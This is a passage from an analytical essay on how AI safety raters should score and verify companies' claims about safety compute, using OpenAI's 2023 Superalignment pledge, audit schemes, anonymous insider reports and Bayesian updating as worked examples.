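AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the procedure above is possible. An audit at that level would catch careless labels and a flattering choice of weeks, but the auditor would be assuming that Larkspur isn't lying to her. At AAL-3 she could also look for machines missing from the log. Brundage and colleagues want compute accounting partly to find undisclosed training runs, which can also distort safety shares. If Larkspur had hidden a run of 2 million chip-hours, its true total would be 12 million, and its safety share would be 16.7 percent instead of 20.

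In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable, AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. For now, a rater can reasonably ask for an audit that would expose carelessness, but not one that would expose determined deception.

### Whether current schemes reach resourcing

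Illinois has gone furthest in law. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and from January 2028 the law requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the auditor must get all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. This access is broad enough that it could easily include job logs.

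The audit's subject is narrower. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on companies' safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the scope more broadly, as compliance with the law's obligations plus an assessment of the company's internal controls. On either description, the auditor has little reason to count safety staff or chip-hours unless the company's framework makes a commitment about them. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits hold companies to their own standards. The auditor would presumably have to check a promise in Larkspur's framework to give its alignment team 5 percent of all chip-hours, but probably not the same promise in a blog post. This gives companies a reason to keep such promises out of their frameworks.

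Raters might not see the answer either, because the company has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but NYU Stern reports that it was dropped during later negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

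The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September 2026 come closer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the evaluators to check that a company follows its own safety practices and keeps its promises, to report incidents, and to help judge how well aligned its models are during and after training. He does not mention staff or compute. But checking that a company keeps its promises could cover a pledge of compute, and Anthropic separately plans to have its evaluators monitor measurements like its compute figures.

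Six METR employees have now started work at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on October 15 they had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

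It is unclear how much METR could publish about compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share with the public. But compute isn't among CNA's examples of redactable material, which are customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR might therefore be free to say whether the July figure of 6 percent was right without publishing the logs. It would also need time to check the figure, and six people have to examine the whole company's risks.

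Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. These are good reasons to give METR's word less weight than that of a legally required auditor that the company can't dismiss. They matter less for compute than for most of METR's work, because friendship can bias a judgement about risk much more easily than a sum of chip-hours.

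OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators, but fewer details are available. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says only that OpenAI will let third parties evaluate its models, which would not cover its compute. The White House accord of the same month is even vaguer. As Anthropic describes it, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which they could do with or without auditing safety compute. None of these schemes obliges a company to let an outsider check its general claims about safety staff or compute.

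### When silence is bad news

The case for withholding credit anyway comes from two economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Both consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers. The seller can keep quiet but, unlike in cheap talk, can't lie, because buyers can check whatever the seller shows them.

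Suppose companies' safety efforts deserve scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each company can prove its score with no effort or expense. If a rater gives every silent company the average, 5, all the companies above 5 will prove their scores. The remaining silent companies average 2.5, so the rater lowers their score to 2.5, and those above 2.5 prove theirs too. This continues, without anyone forcing companies to disclose, until only the very worst are silent and the rater can fairly give them zero.

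The process stops early when proving a score has a downside for the company. Suppose that providing proof is as bad for a company as losing 2 points. It will then come forward only if its true score is more than 2 points above what it would get by staying silent. Companies with true scores between 0 and 4 stay silent. Their average is 2, and a company at exactly 4 gains nothing by proving its score. A rater who gives them all zero is too harsh by 2 points on average. If providing proof is as bad as losing 5 points or more, no company comes forward, and the rater learns nothing from silence.

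Confidentiality has a similar effect. Suppose that half of the companies can't prove anything, for reasons unrelated to how much they do for safety, while the other half can prove what they do without difficulty. Some of the silent companies are then very good, so the average among silent companies settles at about 4.1. Any company below that can stay silent and be mistaken for one that can't prove its claims.

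Safety compute is closer to these last two cases than to the first, though cost is a small part of the problem for a large company. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost about a thousandth of what the New Yorker estimated OpenAI's pledged compute might be worth. The same bill could be a serious obstacle for a small developer. Secrecy is a better excuse, but it gets weaker as companies let evaluators in, because an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can publish a verdict without releasing the logs. Brundage and colleagues sensibly propose that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access "without adequate justification", as financial auditing standards already allow, and a rater could do the same.

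### Zero or "unverified"

The main objection to the rule is that it treats honest companies like dishonest ones. In the earlier example of 100 companies, 27 truthfully claimed to give safety at least 5 percent of their compute. Without an auditor, all 27 score zero, along with every company that lied or said nothing. A reader who sees the zeros may well conclude that none of these companies does any safety research.

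If no company can get its claims corroborated, every company loses the same points and the ranking doesn't change. The rule is more unfair when only some companies can, because a rich company that pays for an audit can outrank a poorer one that does more for safety.

The usual reply is to write "unverified" in the cell instead of zero. This is more honest, but the rater still has to calculate a total, and the obvious method, leaving the indicator out, undoes much of the rule's benefit. Suppose safety compute is worth 10 points out of 100 and Larkspur has earned 60 of the other 90. Its score is 60 percent if the rater gives it zero for compute, but 60 out of 90, or 66.7 percent, if the rater leaves compute out. If an audit would show that Larkspur deserves 2 of the 10 points, its score would be 62 percent, so it does better by refusing the audit. It gains from an audit only if it expects at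 least 7 points, so leaving the indicator out rewards the silence that Grossman and Milgrom would count against a company.

Publishing a range is better. Larkspur's score is between 60 and 70 percent, depending on a claim that nobody has checked. It becomes 62 if an audit supports 2 points for the claim, or 69 if it supports 9. A rater who has to rank companies by a single number can use the bottom of the range, which gives every company a reason to seek an audit. Readers can see from the label that the missing points reflect a lack of evidence.

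A rater should label a claim "unverified" if the company has no way to prove it, but give it a zero if the company turned down a reasonable offer to check it. Wang and colleagues gave a zero for every kind of missing evidence, but they published a reason beside each score, so readers can at least tell "no relevant evidence found" from a document that fell short.

### What OpenAI could have proved in July 2023

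OpenAI would have scored zero in July 2023 on a ten-point indicator for devoting a fifth of its compute to controlling future AI, the same as a competitor that had promised nothing. It had named two leaders for the new team, which was good evidence that the team existed. But the team had published no research, no outside body was due to receive anything, and no filing covered the compute. Even an auditor with full access could not have confirmed that OpenAI had kept its promise, because the work had barely begun.

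An auditor could still have checked the parts of the promise that should already have existed. She could have used purchase orders to work out how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 5, and asked for the budget, the schedule and the definition of qualifying work. One of the people Kahn later interviewed said there had never been clear metrics for the 20 percent. If so, OpenAI would have had to write some for her or admit it had none, and the rater would have learned about the problem in the first month.

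A company that scores zero for delivery can still earn points for its promise. If the rater again splits the ten points between the promise and yearly progress, OpenAI could earn the three points for the promise without corroboration, because anyone can read it on the company's website. It could earn the other seven only after an outsider confirmed its progress figures.

If OpenAI was keeping its word, withholding those points would have been unfair, possibly until July 2027. A better label in 2023 would have been "unverified", with a date for the first check. By July 2024, an auditor could have read a full year of job logs.

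## Changing a score when contrary reports appear

No outside auditor has published an analysis of those logs. But in May 2024, Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to half a dozen unnamed people, the Superalignment team had never received anything close to the 20 percent of compute OpenAI had pledged. Raters who had given OpenAI credit for the pledge then had to decide whether these anonymous accounts were enough to take the credit away.

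### How much proof to ask for

Holding both sides to the same standard works badly here, even though it seems fair. If the rater believes the insiders as readily as she believed OpenAI, she has two conflicting statements and no way to choose between them. If she refuses to lower a score until she sees audited records, the company wins almost every dispute because it owns the records.

Raters would do better to consider what evidence each side could reasonably produce. OpenAI could have answered a false report with a single figure, or shown its job logs to an auditor in confidence. Former employees usually can't take those logs with them, so the most they can offer is a detailed account that others confirm. Raters should therefore accept weaker evidence against a resourcing claim than for it, but still require more than gossip.

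The Future of Life Institute (FLI) comes fairly close to this. It prefers documents from the companies "wherever possible", but credits investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies have not disclosed. Under that policy, Kahn's article should count, because OpenAI published its promise but not what it delivered. FLI doesn't say which source should prevail when a news report contradicts an official statement that it has to assume is truthful. Its reviewers decide, and they sometimes use allegations. In the governance domain, they cited OpenAI's "alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister" as a sign that the company's record on whistleblowing does not match its policy.

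The index shows little sign of the reports about the pledge. FLI's recommendations to OpenAI in the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions mention neither the pledge nor safety compute, and the latest entry on OpenAI's existential safety strategy also omits the pledge. The New Yorker published its figure of 1 to 2 percent between the two editions' cut-off dates for evidence. OpenAI's grade for existential safety rose from D to D+ between the two editions, while its overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. The reviewers may have known about the article and given it little weight, since the grade covers much else.

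AI Lab Watch records broken promises separately from its scorecard. Its *New page* announced a collection of "integrity incidents" at the leading companies. Stein-Perlman had wanted to compare the companies' integrity there, but gave up because he had little confidence in judgements he could not clearly justify. He had followed the compute dispute since it began, and his notes from May 2024 include a TechCrunch report, citing a person on OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the company often denied the team's requests for compute.

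### Judging people who won't give their names

The number of sources matters less than their independence. If each person is twice as likely to report a shortage when there was one as when there wasn't, six independent reports multiply the odds of a shortage by 2⁶, or 64. If all six people are repeating what one colleague told them, the odds only double. Kahn's sources probably fall in between, since people on the same team see some things for themselves and hear others from colleagues. The person who spoke to TechCrunch may also be one of Kahn's six.

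Later retellings add even less evidence. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a long dossier on OpenAI by two watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, and notes that media outlets had already published much of its contents. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman citing an open letter from current and former staff who had lost confidence in the company. The dossier and the congressional letter show that people took the complaints seriously, but a rater who counted either as new evidence would count the same testimony twice.

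A rater should also consider what the sources were likely to know. Kahn describes his sources as familiar with the team's work, while the New Yorker's four had worked on the team or closely with it. These people would know that OpenAI had refused a request for chips. They are less likely to know the company's total compute, which they would need to calculate a percentage, and they may know little about alignment work on other teams. Their testimony is therefore strongest on the refusals, weaker on the 1 to 2 percent figure, and weakest on whether OpenAI as a whole was behind on its pledge.

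Kahn's sources agreed that there was a shortage but disagreed about when it started. This makes the story a little more believable, because people who had coordinated their accounts would probably have settled on a date. The sources also named the executive who delivered the refusals, which gave OpenAI something specific to deny.

OpenAI did not reply to Kahn, but companies ignore reporters for many reasons, so this is weak evidence. Altman and Brockman did respond to Leike's public criticism. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they rejected the charge that the company was rushing out products and said they would accept later releases if safety required them. The passages of their response that Kahn quotes don't address compute. Two months later, five senators asked OpenAI about the pledge and it did not give a figure, which is stronger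 evidence.

Motives can make testimony less reliable. People who have lost their team may exaggerate how badly the company treated it, and some later work for competitors, as Leike does at Anthropic. But Kahn's sources were risking their jobs or equity, which they would be unlikely to do for a story they knew was false.

Some contrary reports are weak and should hardly change a score. thezvi quotes a passage about an inquiry into Altman's conduct, in which Altman says he believed that all the new board members had received oral briefings on the inquiry. One unnamed person "with direct knowledge" calls this an "outright lie". The person may be right, but a rater has only two conflicting accounts and no evidence to check.

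### How OpenAI's exit agreements kept critics quiet

A rater could avoid much of this by accepting only named witnesses, but in May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements made such witnesses very hard to find. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison, described an agreement that barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. It also barred them from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (company stock they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

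Fortune (2024) reported that few people other than Leike spoke up, and called the clause a key reason for the silence. The agreements may also have made public complaints vaguer, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested after current and former employees published their open letter in June 2024. Platformer found only one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, in the article about the letter. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

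OpenAI has since loosened these terms. Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about the equity provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that the company had never used it to take back anyone's equity. In its letter to lawmakers that July, OpenAI promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to BNN Bloomberg. The senators had also asked it to drop any terms that could stop critics from selling their shares in private offers. OpenAI answered that it would not cancel vested equity, which left open whether critics could sell it. OpenAI has also published a whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic is the only other company among the nine in FLI's index that has done so.

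More former employees have since spoken under their own names. Fortune (2025) reported on a court filing by 12 of them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees". Markov now works at Anthropic, so a rater should treat his statement with the same caution as Leike's. The filing concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, not compute, but it suggests that some people who stayed anonymous in 2024 might now be willing to give their names.

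A rule that demands named sources for contrary reports rewards companies for silencing their staff. A rater can avoid this by giving more weight to an absence of complaints when staff are free to speak. Suppose Larkspur and a competitor each make a claim that the rater thinks is 44 percent likely to be true. Larkspur lets its staff speak freely, so if its claim were false, there would be a 60 percent chance of a named employee saying so within a year. At the competitor, which threatens its critics, the chance is 5 percent. Assume that nobody would dispute a true claim. If a year passes without a complaint, the probability that Larkspur's claim is true rises to 66 percent, while the competitor's rises only to 45 percent. On a ten-point scale, Larkspur would score about two points higher.

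Rumour is also a danger, because an anonymous accusation can come from a rival or someone with a grudge, and a rater can't question a person whose name she doesn't know. A reasonable minimum for changing a score is that a journalist knows who the sources are, at least two of them saw the events themselves, the allegation is specific, and the company had a chance to answer. Kahn's article probably meets this standard, although the phrase "familiar with" leaves some doubt about what each source saw.

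### Putting the reports into the formula

Under discounted credit, the rater does not have to declare the reports true or false. She estimates how many times likelier they would be if the company's claim were false than if it were true. This number is called a likelihood ratio. If *p* is the probability she gave the claim before the reports and *L* is the ratio, her new probability is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*L*)

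The rater gave the pledge a probability of 0.44 in July 2023. If the reports are five times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the probability falls to 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.56 × 5), or about 0.14, and the score falls from 4.4 points to 1.4. The ratio of five is illustrative, because nobody has measured how often reports like these turn out to be right. The table shows how much the result depends on the ratio.

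| Probability before the reports | *L* = 2 | *L* = 5 | *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A rater who trusted OpenAI enough to start at 0.79 falls to 0.43 with a ratio of five, almost exactly where the more cautious rater began. If raters publish the ratio, readers can see whether two raters disagree about the company or about the new evidence.

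The right ratio also depends on which claim she is scoring. If the claim is that the team had a standing allocation of a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute, Kahn's report would be very surprising if the claim were true, and a ratio of 20 might be too low. If the claim is that OpenAI will give the promised amount to superintelligence alignment by July 2027, a ratio of about 2 is more reasonable, because a company that planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year could also have kept its team short of compute in the first. A ratio of 5 is a compromise for a rater who has not decided between these readings, but she would do better to choose one.

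### The pledge's score from 2023 to 2026

Suppose three raters use different rules to score the same ten-point indicator, which measures whether a company devotes a stated share of its compute to controlling future AI.

| Date | Full credit | Discounted credit | Credit only with corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, pledge | 10 | 4.4 | 0, "unverified" |
| May 2024, Kahn's report | 10 | 1.4 | 0, "disputed" |
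| August 2024, after the restatement | 0 | 0.7 | 0, "disputed" |
| April 2026, New Yorker report | 0 | 0.4 | 0, "disputed" |

The rater who gives full credit ignores Kahn's article, because OpenAI had not withdrawn its statement. She takes the points away in August because of Altman's company-wide version of the pledge, not because of leaks. Her rule requires her to believe that version, and under it OpenAI no longer states any share of compute for controlling future AI. A more lenient rater could decide that the 2023 announcement still applies and leave the score at 10.

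Under discounted credit, the restatement changes almost nothing, because a company would say it was keeping its promise whether or not it was. The rater does halve the odds because the progress figure is missing, using the earlier assumption that silence after a year is twice as likely from a company that is not keeping its promise. This drops the score to 0.7. She lowers it again after the New Yorker's report, this time using a ratio of 2 instead of 5, because some of the magazine's four sources may already have spoken to Kahn. Even a ratio of 5 would only have brought the score down to 0.2, so by 2026 the choice of ratio hardly matters.

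Under the corroboration rule, a contrary report can't lower the score, because the score was zero from the start. Without the label, readers couldn't tell a company whose own staff dispute its claim from one whose claim nobody has examined.

### Whether to correct old grades

Raters should change an old grade if they misread the evidence they had at the time. For example, a rater who awarded points in 2023 because she thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its future compute should correct that grade. But a score of 4.4 in July 2023 was a reasonable estimate, and the reports of May 2024 do not make it a mistake. Replacing it with 1.4 would make the rater look better informed than she was and hide how well her discounts predict the truth.

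Leaving the old score unchanged causes a different problem when a rater publishes trends, as FLI does by showing how each company's grade has changed since the previous edition. If the score falls in May 2024, readers may think OpenAI's conduct got worse that month, although one of Kahn's sources said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. The rater can publish two series, one with her original scores and one with her current estimate for each date.

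Changing a score after contrary reports appear would be difficult for FLI, because its reviewers grade whole domains and the panel changes between editions. Two of the eight experts who graded the Winter 2025 edition are not on the Summer 2026 panel. FLI could instead add a dated note to the old grading sheet and leave the grade unchanged.

### Whether one broken promise should affect other claims

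Kahn wrote that his findings called into question whether people should trust OpenAI's other public commitments. The findings should reduce trust in some commitments much more than in others. A later promise of internal compute should lose more credit because it depends on the same kind of budget decision, made out of public view, while a published test result that outsiders can repeat should lose little or none.

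Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate of the effect. A company that has kept three of four comparable promises has an estimated 67 percent chance of keeping the next. If it certainly broke a fifth promise, the estimate would fall to 57 percent. If the rater thinks there is a 14 percent chance that the company kept the fifth promise, she can count it as 0.14 of a kept promise, which gives 59 percent. For a company with no earlier record, the same disputed promise lowers the estimate from 50 percent to 38 percent.

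Counting only broken promises would be unfair to companies that make many promises. Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have more integrity incidents partly because they make more commitments and say more in public. He knew of no incidents at xAI, apart from Musk's personal affairs. But he warned readers not to infer that xAI was trustworthy, because it never talked about safety. A rater should use the share of promises a company has kept, and treat a company that promises nothing as having no record rather than a clean one.

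The rater should also judge each accusation separately. Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project that OpenAI had failed to follow its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The dispute over the compute pledge makes that accusation slightly more believable, but a rater who then uses the accusation to lower the pledge's score is counting the reports about compute twice.

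### A promise that is not yet due

If OpenAI promised the compute for work on the problem rather than to the team, it has until July 2027 to deliver. It could still do so easily, because the promised amount in the earlier example was less than 1 percent of the company's fourth-year compute. A rater who reads the promise this way should therefore write "not yet due, reportedly behind" instead of "broken", and keep more of the discounted score than in the table above.

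She can still respond to changes in the promise itself. Kwon's letter replaced the original four years with "a multi-year period", which has no end date. If she had given OpenAI three points for a measurable promise with a deadline, she could take them back in August 2024, citing the company's own letter. She should also keep July 2027 as the date for her final decision, or any company could postpone a bad grade by restating its promise more loosely.

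OpenAI's silence will be much stronger evidence of a broken promise after the deadline. Suppose 90 percent of companies that had kept such a promise would publish a figure within three months of the deadline, compared with 10 percent of those that had not. If OpenAI publishes nothing by October 2027, a rater who still thought it 28 percent likely that the company had kept its word should lower that to about 4 percent. She should announce this planned reduction in advance, so that OpenAI has time to decide which jobs count and add up the hours.
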